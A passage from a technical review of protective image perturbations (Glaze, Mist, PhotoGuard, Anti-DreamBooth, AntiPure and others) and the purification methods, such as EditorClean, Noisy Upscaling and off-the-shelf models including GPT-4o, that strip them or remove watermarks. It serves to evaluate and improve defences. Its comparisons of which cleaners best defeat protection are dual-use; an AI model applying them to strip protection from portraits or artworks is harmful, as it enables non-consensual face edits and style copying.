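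EOT helps with both problems because VETO then optimises the noise over a fresh crop, resize, rotation and compression at every update, along with the unprocessed picture. However, the noise budget has to be large enough. At 4/255, VETO with EOT gave almost no protection after the simulated social-media processing, and considerably less protection than VETO without EOT on unprocessed pictures. At 16/255, it worked well throughout, but the noise was plainly visible. At the intermediate budget, about half as many edits succeeded after the simulated processing as without protection. DeContext with EOT did about as well there, at 50%, but its noise was more visible.

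These figures may be optimistic, because each test used one fixed setting well inside the range that EOT had covered. For example, the test resized pictures to 83%, while EOT had sampled scales from 45% to 95%. Given what Guo and colleagues found about the ends of a range, a test at 45% or below could give worse results. The pictures were also only 512 pixels wide, so none of them were shrunk nearly as much as a phone photo is.

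A protection designed for one kind of processing can fail under another. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, using 100 portraits from a public face dataset. They compressed protected portraits at quality 75, halved their width and height, or did both in that order. The table gives the PSNR, in decibels, between the outputs from the protected and original portraits. A higher value means the protection changed the adversary's output less.

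| Protection | No processing | JPEG | Halving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | 12.9 | 16.4 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Anti-Forgery | 23.9 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| FaceLock | 16.6 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| FaceShield | 21.8 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| PhotoGuard | 18.3 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Silencer-I | 19.4 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 22.6 |

DF-RAP and Anti-Forgery protect against StarGAN, an older face editor that doesn't use diffusion, while FaceLock and FaceShield protect against diffusion-based editing. For PhotoGuard and Silencer-I, the output was a video of the person talking, made with the diffusion model Hallo.

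DF-RAP was designed for the compression used by social networks, and it withstood JPEG fairly well, but halving the image size almost eliminated its effect. Sun and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that protections struggle with common processing, especially when steps are applied in sequence. The protection from FaceLock and FaceShield changed little after both halving and JPEG compression, and Anti-Forgery lost no more protection from the two together than from halving alone. Guo and colleagues cite this study as showing that a single halving removes most of the protection of existing methods, which is true of DF-RAP but not of FaceShield.

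The study also lacks a control in which the original portraits go through the same processing. A video made from a half-size portrait would differ somewhat from one made from the original, even without noise. The values of about 22 decibels for PhotoGuard and Silencer-I could therefore mean that some protection remains or that none does.

Noise meant to make a commercial service refuse the edit may survive better. *MIRAGE*, which uses this kind of noise, reports that it survived JPEG compression at quality 50. The paper also simulated a screenshot by shrinking the picture to 1,080 pixels on its long side, blurring it slightly and compressing it at quality 75. Among the ordinary kinds of processing, the square crop that social networks use for previews did the most damage, but the protection still worked about 72% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-Image.

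## Removing the noise with a generative model

Resizing and compression discard fine detail from both the picture and the owner's noise. A generative model can be more selective because it has learned what pictures usually look like. An adversary can therefore have such a model reconstruct a protected picture before editing it, a method researchers call purification. The reconstruction keeps what is probable in a natural picture and drops much of the rest, including most of the computed noise.

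### What a reconstruction keeps

Most purifiers add Gaussian noise to the protected picture and then use a diffusion model to remove it. Once the Gaussian noise is much stronger than the protective noise the owner added, the noised picture is almost the same as it would be if the original had never been protected. The model then fills in whatever its training makes most likely.

A simplified calculation shows what survives. As in the analysis of resizing, treat the picture as a sum of waves. Suppose that across natural photographs the strength of one wave follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of s, and that the adversary adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the model then observes a strength of y, the best estimate of the strength before the Gaussian noise is

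$$\hat{y} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\;y$$

For a broad wave, s might be 100. If σ is 10, the model keeps 99% of the observed value. For a very fine wave with s = 2, it keeps only 4%. If the owner's noise had changed this fine wave by 8, a change of about 0.3 would remain.

The formula also applies to the picture's own detail, so if the fine wave came from eyelashes or the weave of a coat, the model removes 96% of that too. Adding more Gaussian noise therefore removes more of both the owner's noise and the picture's detail. Real diffusion models do better than the formula because they use the rest of the picture and can keep fine detail where it belongs, such as along a sharp edge. They also generate new detail to replace what they removed, so the result can look sharp without being accurate. That hardly matters for a landscape, but a slightly altered face may no longer look like the same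 person.

### From classifiers to pixel-space cleaners

DiffPure introduced this procedure in 2022 to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 1,024 photographs with noise of up to 4/255. Without purification, the classifier recognised 78.5% of the clean photographs and none of the perturbed ones. With DiffPure, it recognised 64% of the clean photographs and 63% of the perturbed ones. Purification removed nearly all the effect of the noise, but it also removed detail, which lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about 14 percentage points.

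IMPRESS (2023) tries to remove protective noise that disturbs a latent model's encoder. Passing an ordinary picture through the encoder and decoder leaves it almost unchanged, but a protected picture is visibly altered because of the noise. IMPRESS therefore searches for a picture similar to the protected one that stays unchanged when encoded and decoded. GrIDPure (2024) adapts DiffPure to larger pictures by cleaning overlapping patches and averaging them. It also uses several rounds of light Gaussian noise instead of one round of heavy noise, which preserves more of the picture's structure.

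Xue and Chen found that the usual attacks don't work on pixel-space models, and concluded that an adversary can use such a model to remove protective noise. Their method, PDM-Pure, is built on DeepFloyd IF. They measured the FID between edited pictures and a set of ordinary pictures. It was 166 when the edited pictures had no protection and 297 when they were protected with AdvDM at 16/255. Cleaning the protected pictures reduced it to 200 with GrIDPure and to 161 with PDM-Pure, slightly below the score without protection. However, FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular face has changed.

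Cleaning with a latent diffusion model didn't help at all, with an FID of 300. Xue and Chen think this is because protective noise transfers well between latent models. All the latent models they attacked use Stable Diffusion's encoder, so the noise may well have distorted the pictures' encoding in their latent cleaner in the same way as in the editor. A latent model with a different encoder might do better. Pixel-space cleaners aren't completely immune to protective noise either, since Shih and colleagues found a way to attack pixel-space models, although it had little effect on DeepFloyd IF.

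LightShed, which Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, learns what the noise looks like instead of what pictures look like. Protection tools are usually public, so an adversary can run one on many pictures to get matched pairs with and without the noise. LightShed trains a network on such pairs to estimate the noise in a protected picture, then subtracts the estimate. In principle this avoids the trade-off, because it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. But the network has to learn each scheme, and it can only subtract a pattern regular enough to predict.

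### When failed transfer erases the noise

Zhao and colleagues point out that image generators differ from classifiers because they output another picture. If an adversarial example fails to fool a second classifier, the picture is unchanged and can still fool the first. But suppose an owner computes noise on model A, and the noise doesn't work on model B. An adversary can use B to produce a copy without the noise, then edit the copy with any model, including A. Zhao and colleagues call this "purify once, edit freely".

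For this to happen, B must also drop the noise from its output. A model that reproduced its input exactly would copy the noise too, so an editor that is unaffected by the noise is not necessarily a good cleaner. However, a model that redraws the picture from a compressed code usually loses some of the noise.

Zhao and colleagues built two cleaners to test the idea. EditorClean is a version of FLUX.1 adapted to reproduce a picture without its noise. VAE-Trans is a Stable Diffusion encoder retrained to map a noisy picture to the code of the clean one, much like Lee and colleagues' robust encoder. Zhao's team trained both only on ordinary pictures with random noise, without any protected pictures.

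The test reused the protected pictures from Zhao and colleagues' transfer experiments. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was used both to compute the noise, at 16/255, and to edit the pictures. The 42 pictures, most of them celebrity portraits, had ten instructions and five masks each, for a total of 2,100 edits. The table compares these edits with the edits of the original pictures by PSNR and FID. A higher PSNR and a lower FID mean the adversary has recovered more.

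| Protection | Not cleaned | GrIDPure | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7, 60 | 16.4, 42 | 16.4, 40 | 18.5, 25 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8, 79 | 16.5, 36 | 17.3, 28 | 19.4, 21 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2, 53 | 16.6, 37 | 17.7, 26 | 19.3, 20 |
| Mist | 14.6, 72 | 16.1, 38 | 16.8, 34 | 17.9, 30 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7, 70 | 16.1, 39 | 16.9, 34 | 17.5, 34 |
| Score distillation | 16.0, 43 | 16.5, 34 | 17.0, 31 | 19.1, 22 |
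| No protection | – | 16.6, 38 | 17.6, 27 | 19.6, 19 |

EditorClean raised the PSNR by about 3 to 6 decibels and cut the FID by roughly 50% to 70%. The bottom row shows how much each cleaner changes an edit when the picture has no protective noise. After EditorClean, edits of pictures protected with AdvPaint or DiffusionGuard scored almost the same as edits of unprotected pictures that had also been cleaned. PhotoGuard and Mist kept a little more of their effect. When Zhao and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, all six protections scored between 19.4 and 19.7 decibels after cleaning, so by this measure none of them still had any effect.

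The bottom row also shows that GrIDPure removed most of the noise, since its scores hardly differ between protected and unprotected pictures. This counts against Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that it did worse than EditorClean partly because it is too similar to the models the noise was meant for. Its problem is that it also removed detail. Cleaning *unprotected* pictures with GrIDPure lowered the ImageReward of their edits by 0.27, while AdvDM's noise had lowered it by only 0.08.

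IMPRESS changed the edits of unprotected pictures less than EditorClean did, scoring 20.8 decibels, but it made the edits of protected pictures worse for five of the six protections. Gentle cleaning can still work better when the noise is fragile. Against DiffusionGuard at 8/255, ordinary JPEG compression scored 20.3 decibels, compared with 19.4 for EditorClean.

EditorClean adds Gaussian noise before it reconstructs the picture, and Zhao and colleagues varied the amount. From the lowest amount to the highest, the PSNR fell from 19.6 to 18.6 for DiffusionGuard but rose from 16.8 to 18.2 for PhotoGuard. The adversary has to sacrifice more detail to remove stronger protective noise.

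EditorClean is a transformer, but it was also effective on pictures whose noise Zhao and colleagues had computed on another transformer, the editor Step1X-Edit, so the mismatch doesn't have to be between a U-Net and a transformer. Cleaning lowered the FID of the Step1X-Edit edits from 118–126 to 52–57. The test has no score for cleaned unprotected pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining difference comes from the noise.

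Cleaning also restored the adversary's ability to learn from protected pictures. When a model trained on an artist's works protected with Mist at 8/255, a classifier recognised the artist's style in fewer than 1% of the generated pictures. When EditorClean cleaned the works before training, the classifier recognised the style in 99%, about the same as for unprotected works.

### General-purpose image models

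An adversary may not need a tool built specifically to remove protective noise. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) instructed existing image models to remove the noise, without adapting them. Their eight case studies covered six protection schemes.

Only one of the six schemes, Mist, adds noise to disrupt a diffusion model. UnGANable protects faces against manipulation by generative adversarial networks. SIREN adds a pattern that a fine-tuned model reproduces in its output, so the owner can trace misuse. The other three, PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring, are watermarks, which are hidden marks that a detector can find later. A watermark has to survive cleaning to be detected, so these cases are still a useful test of what cleaning removes.

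The table covers four of the schemes and the four open models, which run from left to right as the smallest diffusion model, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. For UnGANable, the first figure in each cell is the share of faces that a generative network could reconstruct recognisably, which was zero before cleaning. For the other three schemes, it is the share of pictures in which the detector still found the pattern, which was 100% before cleaning. The second figure is the PSNR of the cleaned picture.

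| Scheme | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (faces recovered) | 63%, 29.1 | 64%, 30.7 | 78%, 31.5 | 76%, 31.6 |
| PRC (still detected) | 88%, 23.3 | 0%, 24.0 | 26%, 25.6 | 26%, 28.0 |
| VINE (still detected) | 99%, 22.8 | 72%, 23.0 | 82%, 23.9 | 88%, 26.6 |
| SIREN (still detected) | 15%, 22.3 | 0%, 22.0 | 0%, 22.9 | 2%, 28.9 |

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that more advanced and larger models are better at removing protection. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the weakest in every row, but SDXL, the oldest of the other three, removed the most from all three hidden patterns. The amount of the picture that survives improves more consistently, and FLUX.1 preserved the most in every row. More capable models seem to offer the adversary a better trade-off between removing noise and preserving the picture, rather than simply removing more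 noise. FLUX.1 already has two successors, so the trade-off has probably improved further.

The tests also included GPT-4o's image generator, but mostly on pictures that the open models had failed to clean, because of the cost. It removed the PRC watermark from 99 of 100 pictures that still carried it after FLUX.1. It barely helped against UnGANable, raising the share of recovered faces from 77.8% to 78.6%. GPT-4o tends to redraw a picture, and its cleaned faces scored higher than the originals on an automatic quality measure, but a better-looking face does not help an adversary who needs a particular person's face.

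They also conclude that latent models clean better than pixel-space ones, which seems to contradict Xue and Chen. But the pixel-space cleaner here was DiffPure, with fairly small models trained on ImageNet or celebrity faces. Even so, it removed more of the PRC and SIREN patterns than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the type of model from its capability. Both sets of results fit a simpler rule, which is that a cleaner has to be a good model of pictures and the noise must not work on it. Xue and Chen's latent cleaner probably failed the second condition. FLUX.1 has a different encoder from Stable Diffusion, so it can clean pictures protected with Mist.

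Three of the case studies involve Mist. In one, Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and had a classifier identify the style of the generated pictures. The correct style was among the classifier's top three predictions, out of 40 styles, for 1% of the pictures without cleaning and 75% after cleaning with FLUX.1. INSIGHT, an earlier specialised cleaner, reached 48%. The top prediction was correct for only 4% even after cleaning with FLUX.1. Without a score for unprotected paintings, it's hard to judge how complete the recovery was.

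The other two compared general models with LightShed and another specialised method, Noisy Upscaling. For each method, a model learned to generate images of cats from protected photographs that the method had cleaned, and people compared its images with those of a model that had learned from unprotected photographs. In more than 80% of pairs, they judged the image based on GPT-4o's cleaned photographs a better match for the prompt. With LightShed, they preferred the image based on unprotected photographs in about 85% of pairs or more, but Pleimling and colleagues had halved the width and height of LightShed's usual output, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

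Mist did surprisingly little in this test. Without cleaning, the cats generated after training on protected photographs looked noisier in all 20 pairs, but people saw no significant difference in how well they depicted a cat. The study is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4o produces attractive training pictures than that it recovers something Mist had blocked. Cats are also an easy subject because viewers don't check whether the images show the same cat.

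In a separate test, Pleimling and colleagues trained SDXL on 5,000 pairs of matching pictures, one with UnGANable's noise and one without. The training raised the share of recovered faces from 64% to 70% but lowered the PSNR of the cleaned pictures from 30.7 to 25.3 decibels. Stable Diffusion 3 recovered more faces without this training.

### Noise designed with the cleaner in view

All the protections so far were at a disadvantage because they weren't designed to resist these cleaners. Pleimling and colleagues tried to correct this for two schemes by taking the cleaner into account when computing the noise. For UnGANable, they took 17 pictures that SDXL had cleaned successfully and computed new noise with SDXL in the loop. Cleaning still left 14 of the 17 unprotected. For SIREN, they included FLUX.1 in the training, but the detection rate after cleaning was zero.

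These failures show that adding a cleaner to an existing method can easily go wrong, but not that resistant noise is impossible. In the UnGANable test, SDXL cleaned the picture after every update, and the next update apparently started from the cleaned version, so each update would lose most of its noise before the next could build on it. The loss stopped rising after four updates, which could happen in such a loop even if resistant noise exists. In the SIREN test, Pleimling and colleagues looked for the new pattern with a detector they had trained on the old one, which may well miss the new pattern with or without cleaning. The training itself also went badly, with a loss that rose instead of falling.

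Yang and colleagues made a more careful attempt with AntiPure, which protects against fine-tuning on purified pictures. If P is the purifier and w stands for the weights that the adversary fine-tunes, the owner would ideally solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L_w\big(P(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The owner of a picture would have to find noise that still spoils the training after purification, however well the training goes. Yang and colleagues consider this impractical. The gradient has to pass through many denoising steps. Purification is also random, and its results vary far more from run to run than the protected picture differs from the original, so the owner can't expect to control a faint pattern in the output.

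AntiPure therefore gives up on getting the noise through intact and tries to make the purifier damage the picture instead. It raises the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\left[\left\|n-n_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 e^{\bar{\alpha}_t-1}\,H(\hat{x}_0) + \lambda_2\, e^{-\left\|n_\theta(x_t,t')-n_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|_2^2}\right]$$

where $n_\theta$ is the purifier's denoiser. The first term is its ordinary training error. In the second, $\hat{x}_0$ is the clean picture that the denoiser predicts from the mixture, and H measures the strength of the finest waves in small patches of it. Raising H encourages the purifier to leave a faint grid of texture, which is easier than changing the broad structure of the picture. The third term is largest when the denoiser gives the same answer at step t as at a wrong step t′. This interferes with its ability to adjust to the amount of noise in the picture.

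To test AntiPure, Yang and colleagues protected portraits from two face datasets, with 50 people in each, cleaned them with GrIDPure and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the cleaned images. On the first dataset, the similarity between generated and real faces was 0.61 with AntiPure, 0.64 to 0.67 with AdvDM, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and a variant of Anti-DreamBooth, and 0.69 with neither protection nor cleaning. On the second dataset, it was 0.55 with AntiPure and 0.59 to 0.61 with the other methods. AntiPure protected faces best on both datasets, but the people remained fairly recognisable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and aim mainly for visible artefacts that reveal a generated picture as a fake.

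Heavier cleaning made AntiPure more effective. Face similarity fell from 0.64 after the lightest cleaning to 0.60 after the heaviest, while for Anti-DreamBooth it rose from 0.60 to 0.64. This supports the idea that the purifier itself does the damage. But an adversary who notices the damage can stop earlier. With the amount of cleaning that worked best for the adversary against each method, similarity was nearly the same, at 0.64 for AntiPure and 0.65 for Anti-DreamBooth.

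These results also assume that the owner has the adversary's purifier. Yang and colleagues call AntiPure a diagnostic method and leave better transfer to other purifiers for future work. AntiPure's reliance on fine texture is another weakness, because resizing removes that texture before the purifier starts.

The natural alternative is to put the protective noise in broad waves. In the simplified calculation above, the model kept 99% of a broad wave, and it would keep the same share of protective noise in that wave. BlurGuard shifts its noise toward broad waves, as Anti-I2V partly does. Kim and colleagues report that BlurGuard kept up to 93% of its effect on FID after all the purification they tried, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. These percentages overstate BlurGuard's advantage, because its noise had the smallest effect before purification. After purification, its lead in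 FID was only about 10 points.

VINE also hides its watermark in broad, low-frequency patterns, and it survived the general-purpose models better than the other schemes in the table. Pleimling and colleagues consider this a promising direction for protective noise. However, VINE's pattern is mostly along the edges of the picture, and trimming a very thin border reduced the detection rate to 7%. Protective noise of this kind would have to cover the whole picture, where people may notice it, and still disrupt the editing model after the cleaning model has processed the image.

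### What a fair test would involve

To find out whether *any* noise can survive a particular cleaner, the owner should know that cleaner completely and use it properly. That means solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{n}\left[L\big(P(x+\delta;\,n)\big)\right]$$

where L measures how badly the edit of the cleaned picture fails, and n is the purifier's own random noise, drawn afresh for every update. The perturbation δ has to accumulate from one update to the next, with the cleaner applied only when the owner evaluates it. Where the full gradient needs too much memory, a common shortcut is to run the cleaner normally but treat it as having left the picture unchanged when computing the gradient. The owner should also try a very large budget as a check on the method. If the noise doesn't survive even when it is plainly visible, the optimisation has probably failed, and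 the result tells us little about fainter noise.

A published picture needs protection against more than a known cleaner, so the next step is to keep the protected files unchanged and try cleaning them with models that weren't used to make them. A reasonable minimum would be a pixel-space model, a latent model with an unrelated encoder, a general-purpose editor and a LightShed-style network trained on the new scheme. The adversary should also be able to vary the amount of cleaning or skip it, and keep the best result for each picture, as Kim and colleagues allowed when they tested BlurGuard.

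The test also needs the same edits of unprotected pictures, both before and after cleaning. GrIDPure itself removes detail, and without the row for cleaned, unprotected pictures in Zhao and colleagues' table, that loss would look like surviving protection. AntiPure's main comparison has no such row, so some of the drop in face similarity may come from GrIDPure alone.

A new test should report the share of edits that follow the instruction and still show the right person. An edit of a cleaned portrait can follow the instruction but show a stranger, in which case the owner has kept some protection. Most of the noise in these studies was computed on Stable Diffusion, so the test should also include noise computed on current editors such as FLUX.2.

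## Tests of style and likeness protection under fine-tuning

An editor uses a protected picture once, and its weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning uses the same pictures hundreds of times and changes the model as it goes, so the noise has to survive many training steps. If the owner publishes pictures $x_i$ with noise $\delta_i$, the adversary ends up with the weights

$$\theta^* = A\big(\theta_0,\;\{g(x_i+\delta_i)\}\big)$$

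where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, g is again the processing of the files, and A is the training script. The script determines which parts of the model change, how fast and for how many steps, and the owner knows none of this in advance.

Fine-tuning can weaken the noise's effect, because each step adjusts the weights to lower the error on the protected pictures. But it can also help the owner, because the model may learn a pattern that recurs in every picture and reproduce it as part of the style.

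### What Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Nightshade aim for

Glaze tries to teach the model the wrong style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, argue that most noise wastes its budget on changing shapes and positions, which an artist has no need to hide. They therefore have a diffusion model redraw the artwork x in another style T, and pull the code of the original towards the code of the redrawn version Ω(x, T):

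$$\min_{\delta}\;\left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T))\right\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)-p,\;0\big)$$

Because the two versions show the same scene, most of the difference between their codes should come from style. The second term penalises visible damage only when LPIPS exceeds p, which was 0.05 in the main tests, so there is no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. Glaze picks T at random from styles that are fairly far from the artist's own. Shan and colleagues advise artists to use the same T for all their work, so that every picture pulls the model in the same direction.

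Anti-DreamBooth protects faces, and tries to anticipate how the weights will change. It takes its name from DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that ties a person to a rare word in the prompt. Ideally, the owner would solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*;\,x_i+\delta_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

where L is the denoiser's training error and $L_{\text{DB}}$ is DreamBooth's own loss. An exact solution would require a complete fine-tuning run for every change to the noise. Anti-DreamBooth alternates between short runs instead, in rounds of three steps that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile by Design*, set out:

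1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy briefly on clean photographs of the person.
2. Change the noise to raise the error of this copy on the protected photographs.
3. Train the surrogate itself on the newly protected photographs, and start the next round from there.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes Nightshade, which attacks a concept instead of protecting a style. For example, it can shift the features of dog pictures towards those of cats. This is meant to damage what a model produces for the word "dog", and the damage can spread to related words such as "wolf".

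### Glaze's own tests

Shan and colleagues evaluated Glaze mainly by surveying artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the work of four living artists and of historical painters, then showed each participant four imitations beside four originals. With Glaze, 94% of participants rated the protection successful or very successful for the living artists, and 93% for the historical painters. Without Glaze, under 5% gave those ratings, so participants weren't simply rating everything as successful.

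However, participants could rate the protection as successful either because the noise worked or because the model was bad at imitating. When the imitations came from DALL·E-mega, a weaker model, about 30% of participants called the protection successful although there was none.

### Comparison with imitations of unprotected art

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, avoided this problem by comparing two imitations. One came from a model that had trained on protected pictures, and the other from a model that had trained on the originals. The success rate for an artist is the share of votes for the first:

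$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{votes for the imitation from protected art}}{10\text{ prompts}\times 5\text{ annotators}}$$

At 50%, people can't tell the two apart, and the protection has achieved nothing. At 0%, they always prefer the imitation of unprotected art.

Hönig and colleagues used 18 training pictures from each of five historical and five contemporary artists. They protected every picture with Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest strength, with Anti-DreamBooth, or with the encoder term of Mist. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a widely used public script and generated images for ten prompts, such as "a golden apple". Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the image of higher quality and, separately, the one that better matched the artist's style.

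Hönig and colleagues also tried four ways to get around the protection. One only adds Gaussian noise to the pictures, and another is DiffPure. Noisy Upscaling adds Gaussian noise and then redraws the pictures with a model trained to enlarge noisy ones. IMPRESS++ extends the earlier IMPRESS. The table gives the average success rate over the ten artists, first for quality and then for style.

| Method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
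|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12%, 22% | 22%, 31% | 9%, 19% |
| Gaussian noise | 21%, 31% | 30%, 35% | 21%, 35% |
| DiffPure | 27%, 31% | 32%, 38% | 36%, 37% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32%, 29% | 35%, 28% | 37%, 32% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 45%, 44% | 39%, 42% | 43%, 44% |

The first row is especially unfavorable to Glaze. With no attempt to remove the noise, about 30% of votes on style went to the imitation of protected art. Glaze's own study implies at most 10%, because its participants judged that imitation failed in about 4% of cases without Glaze and succeeded in about 6% with it. An imitation of protected art should win only when one of those two outcomes occurs.

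Hönig and colleagues trace the gap to the training script. The Glaze team sent them the script from the original tests, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the 2.1 named in the paper. This script produced much worse imitations, even from unprotected art. Hönig and colleagues say versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, so a mismatched encoder can't explain the loss of protection. An adversary using a better script would have bypassed part of Glaze's protection without knowing the art was protected.

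Noisy Upscaling worked best overall. When Hönig and colleagues averaged the results of the two questions for each artist, the median was above 40% for every tool. But all six averages in the table are below 50%, so annotators had some preference for the imitations of unprotected art.

The claim that the best imitations were indistinguishable from those of unprotected art depends on a further measure, in which the adversary tries all four methods and keeps the best result for each prompt. Scores on this measure were between 51% and 62%. An adversary can choose among results, but here the annotators' own votes decided which was best, and the unprotected model got only one attempt. If all the images had been equally good and every vote random, choosing the best of four would have scored roughly two thirds, so a score of just over 50% doesn't mean that the protection had no effect left.

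### How far the votes can be trusted

Hönig and colleagues wanted artists as annotators, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools, so the annotators were lay people. A few artists did agree that the methods had copied their styles, but there were too few for statistical analysis. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay people are still relevant judges because they are potential customers. This argument is reasonable for assessing lost sales, but less so for assessing whether an imitation would satisfy an art director.

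Careless answers are a more technical worry, because random votes pull every score towards 50% and make protection look weaker. Hönig and colleagues added checks to filter out poor annotators after a pilot in which the answers were barely better than chance. The results suggest that the checks worked. Mist's score of 9% for quality would be impossible if more than 18% of the votes had been random. Even if 18% were random, correcting for them would lower Mist's score after Noisy Upscaling only from 43% to 41%.

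The test covered only ten artists, and the results varied widely between them. After Noisy Upscaling, the average of the two scores for Glaze ranged from 21% for one artist to 56% for another. Part of this range is chance, because each artist's score for one question comes from only 50 votes on ten pairs of images. The artist with the lowest score was also one whose style the model copied poorly from the original images, so an adversary had little to gain.

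Glaze may work better for the living artists it was made for than for historical ones, but the evidence is only a hint. The small sample matters most for this comparison, which has five artists in each group. With ordinary fine-tuning, the scores for Glaze average 21% for the contemporary artists and 32% for the historical ones, and after Noisy Upscaling they average 38% and 43%. Across all three tools, however, Noisy Upscaling scored almost the same for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). The difference for Glaze fits its team's view that a style the model already knows is harder to protect.

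### The Glaze team's replies

Shan, Wu and colleagues had already made that argument in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), objecting that the IMPRESS researchers had tested their method mainly on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh. When the team ran IMPRESS on protected work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had obvious artefacts. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth, realistic painting, and it blurred pictures that had no protection to remove.

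They also objected to how IMPRESS measured success. It used CLIP to identify the genre of an imitation, and even a very poor cubist picture still counts as cubist. The objection is sound, but it also applies to the original Glaze paper, which used a similar CLIP score alongside the artists' ratings. The team says it stopped using CLIP scores in October 2023. The reply includes only sample images and no user study.

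Hönig and colleagues designed their study partly to answer these objections, with living artists and human judges. In a public notice, the Glaze Project thanked them for their rigour and confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. At first the team also stressed, based on its own reconstruction of the method, that Noisy Upscaling badly degrades pictures, especially faces and textured or high-contrast art. After receiving the original code, the team added that this code produces better pictures than its reconstruction had.

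According to the notice, smooth art with clear colours is the most vulnerable to Noisy Upscaling, whereas in the team's earlier reply smooth paintings were the hardest for IMPRESS to clean. Both could be true, since the two methods work differently, and a style that resists one kind of cleaning may not resist another.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a weak tool is worth having. The Glaze Project compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues reply that a false sense of security can leave artists worse off than no tool at all. Whether it does depends on what artists would otherwise do. In the survey for the original Glaze paper, 53% of the artists who post their work online said they had posted less or removed pictures because of AI imitation, or expected to. Trusting a weak tool harms artists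 who would otherwise have taken their pictures down, but those who would have posted them anyway lose little more than some visible quality.

### Later versions of Glaze

Glaze 2.0 came out in April 2024, as CG Channel reported, after Hönig and colleagues had finished their user study. They tested the new version on one artist's work, without annotators, and found that Noisy Upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation. The artist draws in a cartoon style, which the Glaze Project considers most vulnerable but for which it had also announced the biggest improvements. A similar check of Mist's second version on the same artist's work had the same outcome.

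Glaze 2.1 contains changes aimed at Noisy Upscaling. According to the notice, this version protects better than earlier ones, and the effect of the attack varies a lot between styles. The evidence given for both claims is sample images, not measured rates. The Glaze Project has since released version 2.2, which supports newer Nvidia graphics cards. The announcement on the project's home page does not claim stronger protection.

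The team keeps the source code closed to make tailored attacks harder, but this also hinders outside testing. Hönig and colleagues had to use the Windows program, which let them choose between three preset strengths but not set an exact perturbation budget.

The Glaze Project states on an undated explanatory page that screenshots, cropping, resizing, compression and added noise do not break Glaze. This is roughly right for noise alone, which raised Glaze's average score in the comparison only from 26.5% to 32.5%. Glaze holds up less well when a model then redraws the noisy picture. On the same page, the project calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and says that it works less well, or not at all, for styles that the base model has already learned.

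### Other scripts and unprotected pictures

Protections other than Glaze also depend on the training script. In *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on protected faces in several ways and varied whether training changed the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers for the denoiser. The table gives the FID of the generated faces, where a higher value means stronger protection.

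| Fine-tuning method | Text encoder | No protection | AdvDM | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | trained | 102 | 240 | 382 |
| Direct | frozen | 155 | 145 | 158 |
| LoRA | trained | 120 | 425 | 439 |
| LoRA | frozen | 157 | 227 | 237 |
| DreamBooth | trained | 96 | 380 | 408 |
| DreamBooth | frozen | 149 | 173 | 215 |

Much of the damage seems to come through the text encoder. When the text encoder was frozen during direct fine-tuning, neither protection had a clear effect on FID. The CLIP score, a second measure of quality, still fell from 0.83 to 0.54 with Anti-DreamBooth, so some protection probably remained. Freezing the text encoder also gives the adversary worse faces even without protection. A protection tested with only one of these scripts could look excellent or nearly useless, depending on which one was used.

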